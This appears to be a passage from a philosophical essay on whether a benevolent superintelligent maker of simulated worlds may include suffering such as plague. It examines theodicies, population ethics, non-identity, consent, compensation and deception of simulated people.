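| Suffering counts six times | −300 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 0 |
| Critical level of 35 | 200 | −500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Only miserable lives count | −800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The happier painless world ranks first or ties for first in every row. Creating nobody would rank above it if the critical level were higher than 45, but the plague world would not rank above it at any critical level.

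On the total and average views, the break-even point is +37. At exactly that figure, the maker might as well toss a coin between a world where everyone has a good life at +37 and one where ten people have lives of misery. Few people would really be indifferent. Those who think the painless world is better at that point already care about more than the total, and they should accept painless lives that are somewhat less happy. If suffering counts *k* times as much as happiness, the painless world is better whenever each life in it is worth more than

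$$45 - 8k$$

This is 37 if suffering has no extra weight, 29 if it counts double, and 21 if it counts triple. A maker that counts suffering triple should therefore choose the painless world even if the people there are less than half as happy as the ninety who escape the plague.

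## Fourth step: whether any reason is good enough to include pain

The plague world could be as good as a painless one only if we assume that its greater happiness came with a risk of plague. So anyone who defends a painful world has to name something good that actually depends on the pain.

David Pearce thinks no reason is good enough to include pain, and on HedWeb he makes the strongest case against ancestor simulations. He first objects to the name, which sounds academic even though a faithful copy of the twentieth century would include Auschwitz. He asks how likely our descendants are to re-create Auschwitz, slavery, witch-burning or AIDS.

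Both descriptions are accurate but leave a lot out. The same copy would include the discovery of penicillin and many happy childhoods. Pearce's description is useful because it keeps the maker from treating the Holocaust as background detail, but it doesn't show that nothing could outweigh the Holocaust.

Pearce's argument from opportunity cost is harder to answer. Unless the maker has infinite computing power, every world it runs uses power that could have run another, and a maker that can build paradises for itself can presumably build them for others. Pearce considers the reply that most people value life despite its troubles, so a maker with similar values might want to replay as many lives as possible. He answers that this maker would do better to run paradises, and that our satisfaction with life as it is comes partly from an inherited status quo bias. We look after children who have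 terrible genetic diseases without setting out to create more children who have them.

This argument also counts against running a pleasant world when the maker could have run a blissful one, yet few people would call that maker wicked. It also assumes that a paradise could contain everything valuable in a mixed world, which defenders of hardship deny.

Pearce finally argues that anyone who really understood what it is like to be burned as a witch could not choose to make it happen again. But a battlefield surgeon with no anaesthetic may understand the patient's pain very well and still operate. Understanding the pain rules out trivial reasons for causing it, such as curiosity, but it doesn't rule out every reason.

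Pearce admits that his case is "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof". He also grants that advanced makers might have purposes we can't conceive of. That is possible, but we can't judge whether such a purpose would justify including pain without knowing what it is.

The same four questions apply to every reason people have offered for including pain. Is the pain necessary, or would something painless do the same job? Is there more pain than the job requires? Does the person who suffers benefit, or do only others? Could the maker have done more good with the same resources? Necessity matters most, because even the most permissive theories require it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, note that classical utilitarians might accept vast numbers of suffering people for the sake of even more happiness, but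 only if the suffering were unavoidable.

### Character and virtue

The theologian John Hick thought that people need hardship to become good. In *Philosophy of Religion* (1963), he complains that sceptics imagine God as someone building a cage for a pet, and then ask why the cage isn't more comfortable. He follows Irenaeus, an early Christian bishop, in holding that people start out unfinished and mature morally and spiritually through their own free responses to difficulty, a process he calls "soul-making".

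Hick argues that people need the possibility of harm to develop character. He imagines a world in which nobody can come to harm. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank fills up with money again, and a child who falls off a roof floats to the ground. Nobody has to work or needs help. Courage would have no point there, and Hick thinks people couldn't form the idea of generosity. He concludes that such a world might be very pleasant but would be the worst possible one for developing character.

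A maker could leave out plague without removing all hardship. In *God and the Problem of Evil*, Earp imagines preparing a playroom for two children he loves. He could pad every surface and supply ice cream and films all day, include a bat and ball that an angry child might misuse, or poison the children's food every so often. Hick gives a good reason not to choose the padded room, but an epidemic is much more like the poisoned food. Free people already give one another plenty to struggle with, so Earp asks why that wouldn't be enough to build character.

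Hick could reply that some virtues need natural dangers. A nurse who stays in a plague town shows courage she would never need in a quarrel with her sister. He says that a world without our perils would need others. But those could be much milder. People show courage in small boats, on mountains, and when they tell an employer something unwelcome. Courage also depends on the danger a person believes they face, so someone who runs into a burning house is brave even if the maker would never have let the fire kill anyone. The maker couldn't prevent every death, because people would notice that fires never kill, but it could often do so.

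Earp also objects that our world distributes hardship very badly for this purpose. Some people suffer one disaster after another until they despair or kill themselves, while others have hardly any trouble. The objection applies to Hick because he thinks the growth has to happen within each individual life. Earp quotes him as rejecting the view that the aim is to improve humanity as a whole, with each generation learning from the last. On that view, the uneven distribution might not matter.

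That makes the death of an infant very hard to explain. Suppose a six-month-old girl catches plague, has a fever for a week and dies. She can't meet the illness bravely, and she won't live to use anything she learns from it. If anyone's character improves, it is her parents' or the doctor's.

It may not improve theirs either. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams used the term "horrendous evils" for evils that give most people who do or suffer them reason to doubt that their lives have any positive meaning. Her examples, quoted in Secular Frontier's *Marilyn McCord Adams on Horrendous Evils* (2014), include slow starvation, the Nazi death camps, and being the unwitting cause of the death of the people one loves best. Plague often causes the last of these. A father who carries it home from the market and then buries his daughter may never again think that his life is worth much. Adams thought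 the standard solutions to the problem of evil could not handle such cases. She also objected that they show at most that God produces good on the whole, and neglect whether God is good to each person who suffers. Soul-making seems to offer the individual something, but the baby gets nothing from it and it may destroy her father.

Hick thought his account needed an afterlife because many people die before life has formed their character. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), he argues that if any life is finally wasted, God is either not perfectly loving or not fully in control. He expects an endless good, and he thinks those who reach it will see it as justifying everything they went through. He distinguishes this from compensation, which would give the most to those who had suffered most.

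A maker could provide something similar by moving the baby's mind to a second world when she dies. Suppose she grows up there and becomes brave and kind. If milder hardships gave her those traits, the maker could have started her in the second world. If she needed no hardship at all, Hick was wrong about what character requires. Either way, the week of fever contributed nothing to her character. An endless good can make any finite suffering small by comparison, but it can't make the suffering necessary. Whether happiness in the second world could make up for the fever is a separate question about what the maker owes her.

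Hick also worries that memories of anguish might spoil heaven, and suggests that they may eventually fade completely. But people who had forgotten their suffering could hardly see that it was worth it, even if they kept the character they formed through it.

Soul-making is a decent reason to include difficulty, failure and some real danger, but a poor one to include anything that kills people before they can respond or crushes most of those who do.

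### Free choice

According to the free-will defence, people can't freely choose good unless they can also choose evil, and some will choose evil. Earp thinks the philosopher Alvin Plantinga has used this defence to show that God's existence is logically compatible with evil. A maker needs more than logical compatibility, because it has to decide how much harm to allow.

The free will defence doesn't directly apply to plague, since fleas and bacteria have no free will. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith asks whose free choices could explain deer burning alive in forest fires millions of years ago, or the extinction of the dinosaurs. The answer he finds in C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart is that demons freely chose to cause these harms. But the maker of a simulated world would know whether it had included demons, and could leave them out.

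Human cruelty is a better case for the defence, but freedom doesn't require unlimited power to do harm. None of us can kill people by wishing them dead, and we don't feel less free because of it. A maker could give people bodies that never feel more than moderate pain. Torturers could then cause much less pain, but people could still lie, steal and abandon their friends. Choices would matter somewhat less because less would depend on them, but a man deciding whether to leave his wife when she loses her sight would still have a serious choice to make.

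The victims' freedom counts too. A murderer who succeeds has made one choice and prevented all the choices his victim would have made over the next forty years. So even someone who valued only freedom would have a reason to make murder difficult.

In 1955 the philosopher J. L. Mackie asked why God didn't create people who would always freely choose what is right. A maker might try to do this by simulating only those people. But it may be unable to identify them without simulating candidates in detail, and that search would create the wrongdoers and their victims. It could more easily make people kinder by temperament. Most of us know someone who would never consider torturing an animal, and we don't think that person lacks free will. Kinder temperaments wouldn't prevent every crime, but they would prevent many of the worst ones without taking away anyone's ability to choose.

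### Stable natural laws

Hick also argues that a world without harm couldn't have dependable laws. Gravity would have to stop working whenever a climber slipped, and a stone would have to turn soft whenever someone threw it at a neighbour. Science would be impossible because there would be no fixed order to study, and life would be like a pleasant, aimless dream. He is surely right that people need some regularity, since nobody can build a bridge or plan dinner if objects behave differently each time.

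But a maker could prevent plague without changing any law of nature. A single species of bacterium causes it, and the maker could leave that species out of the world's starting conditions. Humans eradicated smallpox in the 1970s without changing the laws of physics.

If life in the simulation evolves by itself, new diseases may keep appearing. The maker could still choose different laws, such as one that makes pain increase with injury up to a point and then level off. A broken leg would hurt enough to make people rest it, but nothing would cause agony. Such a law would be as regular as gravity, and the people there could study it the same way.

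The maker could also step in occasionally. Hick argues against constant adjustments, which people would notice and come to rely on. If the maker had stopped one strain of plague bacteria from spreading before 1347, no scholar in medieval Europe could have detected it, and every experiment since would have come out the same. A thousand such interventions might be too many, though there is no exact number at which the laws stop being dependable. Wherever the maker stopped, the next victim could fairly complain that one more rescue would have done no damage. That is a reason to prevent the worst harms first, so that the remaining complaints are about injuries like a sprained ankle rather than the death of a baby.

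Stable laws of nature benefit everyone who lives long enough to make plans, including most of the people those laws eventually hurt. The need for stable laws is therefore a fairer reason than many others for accepting the harm that remains, such as injuries from falling off ladders, after the maker has chosen the least harmful laws it can find and prevented the worst disasters.

### Knowledge that helps others

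In *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, Gualeni (2021) assumes that an advanced civilisation would also be morally advanced, and asks why it might still run a world with suffering like ours. He finds two possible justifications if the makers couldn't fully predict or control the simulation. It might be the first to produce anyone who matters morally, so its makers didn't know what would happen. Or they might expect to learn something useful enough to outweigh the suffering. If they had complete control, he thinks they would have nothing to learn, and the only remaining explanation would be that they had accidentally left the simulation running unsupervised.

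The first justification works only once. Gualeni says that after seeing the results, the makers would not be morally allowed to run another simulation. A superintelligent maker could hardly use that justification even once, because it doesn't need an experiment to discover that plague is terrible. But Gualeni is too quick to conclude that makers with complete control would learn nothing, since someone who writes a chess program controls every line of it and still has to run it to find out who wins.

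So a simulation that includes pain might produce real knowledge. Suppose that a new disease is about to kill ten million people outside the simulation, and that a simulated epidemic with a million conscious victims would reveal how to stop it. On the total view, if the lives inside and outside are comparable, the maker should run it. But it is hard to say what the victims' agony would add to the maker's knowledge. To design a vaccine, the maker has to know how the virus enters cells, and it can simulate cells without simulating a conscious person. To plan a quarantine, it may have to know how frightened people behave, which could require simulating minds. It could then simulate people hearing the news and deciding whether to stay at home, and stop before anyone fell ill.

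Answering some questions would require a person in pain, such as whether a new drug relieves a certain kind of agony. But a few volunteers and a few minutes might be enough. Doctors end a trial early when the answer becomes clear, and a benevolent maker would do the same. A century of recurring plague would be far more than it needed to learn about the disease.

The people who suffer for this knowledge get none of the benefit. Gualeni, like Searle, draws a comparison with research on animals. We don't accept such reasoning for human beings. A doctor who infected orphans to save a larger number of other children would go to prison even if it worked. Someone might still think the doctor should do it if ten million lives depended on it and there was no other way. A superintelligent maker would very rarely face that choice, because it would be so good at finding other ways.

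The pseudonymous blogger Philosophy Bear gives the maker a better defence than most. In an imagined conversation, an inhabitant of a simulation asks its maker why she didn't create a paradise. The maker replies that she is running the simulation to find something out and has made sure every life in it is worth living. She would lose her funding if she used the computers for bliss, so the real alternative to this world was no world. Philosophy Bear thinks the maker has done nothing wrong on at least one coherent view of ethics.

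Her answer deals with opportunity cost, since she could not have used the computers for anything better. But her funders could have, so the complaint now applies to them. A benevolent superintelligence with its own computers would be in the funders' position. It would also have to show that the experiment needed its worst episodes, such as a baby with plague, because needing data is a weak reason to include them.

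Gualeni adds that makers with complete control could edit the suffering out afterwards, so that to the inhabitants it would be as if it had never happened. But erasing the memory of an hour's agony wouldn't make that hour any less bad for the people who went through it.

### Variety once the happy lives run out

Almost all these reasons fail when the maker could have run a painless world instead. A maker that had already run all the painless worlds would not have that option, but this could happen only if there were a limit to how many painless lives are worth running. A maker that can copy software could run the same blissful life as often as it liked, so whether there is a limit depends on whether copies are worth anything.

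In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines that we can scan the brains of several equally admirable 21-year-olds who are about to die, and let them live on in isolated computers. We could simulate the lives of *N* different people, or simulate the same life of one of them, Alice, *N* times. If each life has value *V*, both options are worth *NV*, and we should choose the copies because copying software is easier than scanning more brains.

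Many people will find this hard to accept, and Kent distinguishes two ways of rejecting it. On the stronger view, running Alice again adds nothing, because her life is already part of the universe's history and she gains nothing from a repetition she never knows about. On the weaker view, a repetition adds something, but less than a new person would. Repetition usually loses value because we tire of it, as we enjoy an eleventh orange less than the first, but nobody, including Alice, tires of her life being repeated. Kent still can't escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. It also seems unfair to give one person a billion lives and everyone else none.

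Functionalism gives some support to the stronger view. If an experience depends only on how information is processed, it is unclear why processing the same information in two places should produce two experiences. Kent points out that we could think of every wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side, and it would then be unclear how many copies of Alice the computer was running.

If exact copies add little, near-copies can't add much more. Changing the shade of one red cushion in Alice's life doesn't turn her into a valuable new person. Philosophy Bear builds this into a theory called diversity utilitarianism, on which the value of a population depends on how different its members are as well as on how happy they are. A simple version for two people, each with welfare *u*, is

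$$\text{value} = (2 - s)\,u$$

where *s* measures how similar they are, from 0 for two completely different people to 1 for exact copies. Two very different people are worth 2*u*, and two identical ones are worth only *u*. A maker with this view would first run every sufficiently different life that could take place in a paradise. It might then have computing power left over, and get more value from a mixed life of a new kind than from yet another near-copy of a blissful one.

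Scott Alexander had the same idea in his 2015 short story "Answer to Job" (in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…*). Job asks God why he didn't make a perfectly just and happy universe. God says that he did, along with every possible variation on it. When he ran out of those, he made universes with a little evil, and then universes with a lot. He wants to create every possible being whose life contains more happiness than suffering, and Job is one of them.

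A real maker would run out of new happy lives only if it could run more lives than there are different happy ones. Philosophy Bear calls this an insoluble maths problem, but we can make rough estimates. He cites David Chalmers's estimate that a kilogram of matter could simulate a century of life for ten billion people. He puts the galaxy's mass at 1.5 trillion suns, which is about 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> kilograms (his own conversion, 10<sup>40</sup>, is too low). Turning all of it into computers would allow about 3 × 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Sotala and Gloor cite a more cautious estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> minds for each star. If 100 billion stars each supported that many for ten billion years, with a new generation every century, the total would be about 10<sup>44</sup> lives.

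Suppose lives can differ in *n* independent yes-or-no ways that matter, such as whether someone raises children or learns to play an instrument. There are then 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations. Only 175 differences would give about 5 × 10<sup>52</sup> combinations, which is more lives than the galaxy could run.

Many of those lives would be near-copies, differing in one or two ways out of 175. We can allow for this by requiring any two lives to differ in at least a quarter of the ways that matter. A standard result in coding theory, the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, guarantees that the maker could still find at least about

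$$2^{0.189\,n}$$

lives that are all this different from one another. If there are a thousand ways that matter, that comes to more than 10<sup>56</sup> lives, or over ten thousand times as many as the galaxy could run. Some combinations may be impossible in a painless world. But even if only one in a trillion were possible, a little over 200 further differences would make up for it.

So the happy lives run out only if very few differences matter. If only 100 did, there could be at most about 10<sup>30</sup> distinct lives, and a maker with a galaxy would create them all. Kent shows that, on natural mathematical assumptions about the range of possible lives, a large enough population must contain near-duplicates, but he adds that this population may be larger than the number of people who could ever live in the part of the universe we can reach. The maker might also be able to make more differences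 matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom is unsure whether a being who lived for a billion years would run out of art, and suggests that whenever it ran out, it could learn to care about finer distinctions.

Even if a maker ran out of painless lives, it could simulate lives that were blissful apart from one stubbed toe, and then lives with one bad headache. It would reach horrors such as plague only after exhausting an enormous range of lives with small troubles.

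Variety is an especially weak reason to include the suffering of infants. Babies who die of plague at six months have had much the same life, without the time to diverge that can make the lives of people who die at seventy very different. If near-copies of a life add little value, a maker that wants variety has almost no reason to include more than one such baby.

A defender of the theory must also decide whether copies of an agonising life add almost nothing, as copies of a happy life do. If so, torturing a million identical people is scarcely worse than torturing one, which hardly anyone will believe. If instead repeated suffering counts in full and only repeated happiness loses value, mixed worlds become harder to justify, because the pain in them counts in full while much of the happiness doesn't.

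Alexander's Job also asks about people whose lives are so bad that they would rather never have existed. God answers that a Job who knows about such people is a different Job from one who doesn't, so a universe that includes them is still a net good as long as they are a minority. On this account, they suffer to add variety to somebody else's life. Job suggests using unconscious bodies instead, and God refuses to say whether he did. A benevolent maker should at least leave these people out, since variety justifies a painful life only if the person living it is better off for having lived.

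### Bringing back the dead

The nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov thought that the living have a duty to resurrect everyone who has ever died. Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice* (2019), proposes to do this by simulation. A future AI would gather every surviving trace of the past, including DNA, letters and archaeological remains, and simulate a human history consistent with this evidence. Whenever someone died in the simulation, the AI would record the state of their mind, then wake them in an afterlife that at first resembled the one they had expected. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, accept that no method of revival is possible yet.

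If this worked, the same people who suffered would benefit. A woman who died in 1349 would relive her life and then have another one. But she benefits only if the person who wakes up is her. Turchin assumes that a good enough copy is the same person. If that is false, the maker has put a new woman through the Black Death and wrongly told her that she is the one who died in 1349.

The maker also has to know what she was like. Philosophy Bear suggests making a vast number of attempts at each person, so that one of them comes out nearly right. Each independent yes-or-no fact about her that the records leave unsettled doubles the number of attempts needed to cover every possibility, so just 20 such facts would require 2<sup>20</sup> attempts, or slightly more than a million. Each attempt would be a conscious woman with plague, and only one would match the original woman on all 20 facts.

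Turchin has a stranger solution that needs only one attempt. Suppose Bob wants to bring back his friend John, but the records don't show whether John's surname was Smith or Simpson. Bob uses a random quantum event to choose the surname, then simulates a life with it. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of a quantum multiverse, there are other Bobs, some of whom lost John Smith and others John Simpson. As long as they all do the same, each John comes back somewhere. This avoids the million failures, but Bob may get another Bob's friend instead of his own, and the method depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics.

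It is also doubtful that the dead would have to suffer again. Turchin would skip only unbearable pain, such as burning to death, and would set the threshold so high that most people never reach it. He would keep other pain because painful experiences shape people, so the more of them the AI leaves out, the less accurate the copy will be. He describes someone who has toothache all night and then has to decide whether to pay for an implant. The AI could simulate the night to find out what they decided, or skip it and choose at random, which spares them the toothache but may get the decision wrong.

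The pain of dying, however, involves hardly any trade-off. A final illness doesn't shape any later life, so the maker could record the woman's mind the day before her fever began and wake her from there. She would lose a few terrible days and remain the same person in every way that her friends would notice. The maker could also leave out the six-month-old baby's death from plague, which formed no part of any character worth restoring.

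The baby's mother is a harder case. If she lived for another thirty years, grief may have changed what she believed and whom she loved, and a woman who had never lost a child might not be recognisably her. Her suffering could therefore be necessary, at least if the maker can't work out its effects without putting her through it. This is one of the few reasons for including grief that might justify thirty years of it.

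Resurrecting someone would still have to be a better use of resources than creating someone new, who could be happy from the start. Turchin replies that we spend a great deal on caring for the terminally ill, although it would be cheaper to let them die and pay for healthy babies. But those patients are alive and want help, and treating them doesn't usually involve making them repeat the worst years of their lives. Turchin also argues that if we owe resurrection to our parents, they owe it to theirs, and so on back to the first humans. That may give a grieving daughter a reason to bring back her mother. A maker with no ancestors would need a different reason, such as a request from the daughter, and it could grant that request without re-creating earlier periods such as the fourteenth century.

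## Fifth step: what the maker owes the people it creates

A plague victim could accept that the maker had a good reason for including the plague and still object that it had no right to use her. On the total view, creating the plague world, with its ninety happy people and ten victims, is better than creating nobody. But a good total doesn't show that the maker has treated all hundred people properly. A surgeon who kills a healthy man to save five patients with his organs also produces a good total, but he still wrongs the man.

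### The maker's defence

In Philosophy Bear's imagined conversation, the maker who had funding only for this world also asks the complaining inhabitant, "Would you prefer you'd never existed?" The inhabitant says no. This is a powerful defence because most complaints about someone's actions mean "I would have been better off if you had acted differently", and the inhabitant can't say that.

Makers with unlimited funding can use the same defence. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She is too young to give him a good start, and he will suffer for it all his life, though his life will be worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. Her decision therefore wasn't worse for the child she had. Parfit still believes it would have been better to wait, but it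 is difficult to explain why, and he calls this difficulty the non-identity problem.

Large decisions can change who exists across a whole population. Parfit asks how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. Similarly, if a maker leaves plague out of a world's starting conditions, people will marry different partners and conceive at different times. Within a few centuries, probably nobody born there would also have existed in the version with plague. A woman born in 1600 in the plague version owes her existence to the Black Death, so she can't say it made her worse off.

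A woman who catches plague in 1348 has a much better complaint, because she already exists. If the maker had killed the bacteria a week earlier, she would have been the same woman without the fever. McMahan's *Compensation for Wrongful Life?* makes a similar point about a frozen embryo that will become the same child whenever a doctor implants it, but the child will have a harmful condition if the doctor implants it during a certain period. A child born with the condition can complain that the doctor could have created her without it. A maker that stores people's minds as files will often be in the doctor's position, since it can start the same mind in a healthier world.

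Even where the defence applies, it excuses too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who sign a $50,000 contract with a rich man to conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living, and without the contract would almost certainly never have existed. What the couple did is outrageous, even though they can give the same defence as Philosophy Bear's maker, including the part about the money.

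### Explaining what is wrong

One explanation is that we can harm people without making them worse off. In Seana Shiffrin's example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits you on the head. You end up richer, but the blow still harmed you. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) argues that causing someone pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harms them even if they would not otherwise have existed. On her account, a surgeon who removes your appendix harms you by cutting you open, but the operation is permissible because leaving the appendix in would be worse.

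Harman applies this to a careless policy on radioactive waste, which will cause cancers and deformities and also change who is conceived. The people who live under it will enjoy many good things, but so would the different people who would have lived under a careful policy, without the cancers. The careless policy's only other advantage is convenience. Harman concludes that it is wrong to harm people when an alternative offers parallel benefits without parallel harms.

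On this view, a maker acts wrongly if it chooses the plague world when it could have made an equally happy painless one. If the painless lives are worth only +30, the benefits aren't parallel, and the case is less clear. Harman still thinks that benefits don't easily outweigh harms, even when both go to the same person. Her test for bodily harm compares a person's state with normal health for their species, so a maker could design a species that normally dies at twenty without those early deaths counting as harm. It couldn't excuse agony that way, since agony is just as bad for someone whose whole species suffers it.

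Another explanation is that creating someone can violate their rights. Archard's *Wrongful Life* argues that we violate a child's right to something if we knowingly and avoidably put her in circumstances where she can't enjoy it, and that creating her in those circumstances is one way of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Woodward's example of an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The agent has saved the man's life but still violated his right to equal treatment.

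Parfit objects that people who are glad to exist may have waived the right. We don't accuse a surgeon of assault for performing heart surgery on an unconscious patient who needs it, because we assume the patient would agree. The rights view also seems too harsh on an enslaved couple who can't escape and whose child will inevitably be a slave. Hallie Liberto's account of exploitation helps with both objections. Kavka's couple treat their child unfairly for their own gain, while the enslaved couple gain nothing from their child's slavery. A maker that created people for their own sake, in the least painful world it could build, would resemble the enslaved couple, but one that included disease because it wanted the data would be much closer to Kavka's couple.

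The choice might also be wrong even if it wrongs no one. Parfit suggests that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. On this view, a maker that creates a hundred people at +25 instead of a hundred different people at +30 has chosen badly, even though none of the people it creates has grounds for complaint.

A British court case shows why it matters whether a wrong has a victim. McMahan discusses Evie Toombes, a successful show jumper with spina bifida, who sued her mother's doctor, claiming that he had failed to advise her mother to delay conception and take folic acid. The doctor disputed this, but in 2021 the court found him liable, although it accepted that waiting would have produced a different child. McMahan thinks that if the facts were as Toombes said, the doctor acted wrongly because a better-off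 child could have existed instead. But Toombes has a good life that she would not have had without his mistake, so it is hard to see why he should owe her compensation. If the only objection to a maker's choice were that better-off people could have existed instead, the maker could admit that it chose badly and still deny owing its people anything.

### When the answer is yes

The maker's defence fails completely for the ten plague victims at −80, because if asked, they could truthfully say they would prefer never to have existed. A baby couldn't answer, but on the stipulated score her life was bad for her too. McMahan argues that creating such a person is bad for them, though not *worse* for them, since otherwise there would have been nobody to be better off. He admits that this makes it harder to defend the asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones. The philosopher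 David Heyd rejects this argument because he thinks we can't compare a life with never existing. He therefore holds that creating someone in torment doesn't wrong them, which is much harder to believe than McMahan's view.

Philosophy Bear's maker falls back on a weaker claim, that humanity as a whole experiences more good than bad. That may be true of the plague world, but it gives the ten victims no reason to withdraw their complaint. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that you can't make up for stealing from one person by giving a stranger a generous present.

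### How good a created life has to be

Shea proposes, as a minimum standard, that nobody should create a world where the average life is not worth living. The plague world meets this standard, with an average of +37, so the standard is too weak to protect the plague's victims. Requiring every life to be worth living would protect them, but it would still permit creating Kavka's slave child, whose life is worth living.

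A higher line would exclude more of these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bonnie Steinbock thinks that we wrong a child if we create them without a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships with others. It is hard to say exactly where this line falls. If it is at +20, the painless world at +30 passes. But under any such line, a maker could still add a pointless week of agony to an excellent life, as long as the life stays above it.

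The most demanding standard would require the maker to give each person the best life available to them. Robert Merrihew Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, describes a world that isn't the best possible but in which every life is worth living and nobody would have been happier in any other world. He argues that its creator has wronged no one. Grover, in *This world, 'Adams worlds', and the best of all possible worlds*, names such worlds after Adams but thinks they are of little use in theodicy.

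Adams doesn't think a creator has to go that far. Someone who demands a happier world may be demanding special treatment at other people's expense. He also suspects that for every possible world there is a better one. If so, it would be unreasonable to blame a creator for not making the best. The same may be true of individual lives. If a maker could always add another happy year, it couldn't create anyone without failing a duty to give them the best possible life.

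Refusing to give someone another happy year is very different from allowing them to suffer a fever. A more reasonable standard is that every life should be clearly worth living for the person who has it, and that the maker should prevent serious suffering whenever it can do so without a comparable loss to that person or others.

Bradley and Saad's account of wrongful suffering supports the second part. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. To test whether Emma will keep the values it wants, the company puts her through betrayal and bereavement, and it regularly erases her memory. Bradley and Saad think causing suffering can be acceptable when the suffering is good on balance, as when it makes a runner's finish a greater achievement, or when it is necessary to prevent a greater harm, as in medicine. The company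 wrongs Emma because nearly all of her suffering is avoidable and it isn't primarily for her benefit.

On this account, the maker wrongs the plague victims even if it didn't choose them individually. Bradley and Saad think that exposing Emma to a substantial, foreseeable risk of suffering is a further wrong, and the maker exposes all hundred inhabitants to the plague. They would start out sceptical of a claim that the plague will prevent greater suffering elsewhere, because people have so often used the greater good to excuse atrocities against outsiders. But they don't rule out such a justification in principle, so a maker that had no other way to save ten million lives might have one.

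### Consent

Philosophy Bear suggests that people in a simulation might have agreed to enter it and then forgotten. They would have to have existed beforehand, which raises what Bradley and Saad call a start-up problem, because no one can consent to the process that makes them able to consent. A maker could largely avoid this problem by creating people in a painless world, letting them grow up there, and then asking for adult volunteers to enter a world with pain. They wouldn't have consented to being created, but they wouldn't have suffered from it either.

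Consent is more doubtful if the maker removes the volunteers' memories. Suppose a woman agrees to spend forty years as a medieval peasant, with a false childhood and no memory of her real one. If memories are a large part of what makes someone the same person, the peasant who catches plague may not be the woman who agreed to it. Even if she is, she can't withdraw from an agreement she doesn't know she made. Nozick's experience machine, as Shea describes it, wakes its users every two years so they can choose again. A maker could do the same, and wake people much sooner if they were in agony. It would also have to keep conscious children out of the plague, because no child born in the simulation could have volunteered.

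Hypothetical consent avoids the need to ask anyone. Philosophy Bear suggests that a maker might justify our suffering by saying that we would agree to it if we understood the full situation. But the answer depends on what we let the imagined person know. In the plague world, someone who knows only the odds might well accept the gamble, while someone who knows they will be one of the ten will refuse. If the maker also designed the person's preferences, it could have designed them to say yes.

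We rely on hypothetical consent for an unconscious patient because we can't ask them and they are in danger. Neither reason applies well to the maker, since it can create people somewhere safe and ask them later, and people who don't exist aren't in danger.

Survivors may consent afterwards and sincerely say that they are glad it all happened. But the people who died in agony cannot, so the survivors' opinions are a very biased sample. Survivors may also mean that they are glad to exist. Adams (1979) argues that we would not be ourselves without many great evils in the past, though he denies that this fully explains why a good God would allow them. Parfit discusses a girl who has a son at 14, and thinks the son could accept that it would have been better if she had waited, without regretting his own life. An inhabitant born in 1600 can likewise be glad to be alive and still think that the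 maker should have left out the Black Death.

### Compensation and an afterlife

Philosophy Bear's maker could give a simulated afterlife to people whose lives were worse than not existing. Suppose a plague victim's life was worth −80 and her afterlife is worth +200. Her existence as a whole is then worth +120, so she no longer has reason to wish that the maker had never created her.

Shea doubts that an afterlife could make up for undeserved suffering. An afterlife of endless pleasure would be like Nozick's experience machine, which many people would find unsatisfactory. A richer one would be another virtual world with its own troubles, and the victims of those troubles would also need compensation. This is a reasonable worry about human engineers, but a superintelligence might be able to build a second world that was both interesting and safe, so that nobody there would need compensation.

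Even a perfect afterlife wouldn't justify the plague if the maker could have given her the same afterlife without the plague. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he couldn't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. He might make it up to her later, but he would still have wronged her. If a later benefit were enough to justify an earlier harm, a maker who could provide a heaven would be justified in torturing anyone first.

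A later benefit can justify suffering only when the suffering helps to produce it, as when a painful operation restores someone's sight. Otherwise, the benefit only compensates for the suffering. A maker that has already caused a plague still has good reason to provide an afterlife, but the promise of an afterlife doesn't justify causing the plague.

It is hard to say how much repair the maker owes. McMahan notes that compensation normally makes victims as well off as they would have been without the harm. Someone who would otherwise not have existed has no such level. Compensation that only cancelled the harm might leave them with a life worth zero. McMahan finds it hard to explain why, but he thinks the person responsible clearly owes more. The answer is easier for the woman who caught plague in 1348. The maker owes her at least the life she would have had without the fever.

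### Telling people the truth

People who don't know that they live in a simulation can't ask to leave it or seek compensation from its maker. Philosophy Bear nevertheless thinks deception is a relatively weak charge, and that even a modest justification could excuse a maker for not telling us. Shea is stricter about hiding the truth. He accepts that some people would find it deeply troubling, and that it might make their science and politics seem trivial, but he doesn't think this justifies hiding it, just as it wouldn't justify a government suppressing inconvenient research. He compares the maker to parents who know something important about their adult child's genetic history. They needn't announce it at once, but they shouldn't systematically deceive the child. He thinks the maker should also leave its people some way to find out.

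The deception is more serious when people could do more with the truth. A contented farmer in a painless world loses little by believing that his fields are made of ordinary matter. But a mother whose son is dying of plague could ask for a cure if she knew that someone was listening and able to provide it. If a simulation works only as long as she never finds out, that is a strong reason not to run it.

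### Leaving, stopping and switching off

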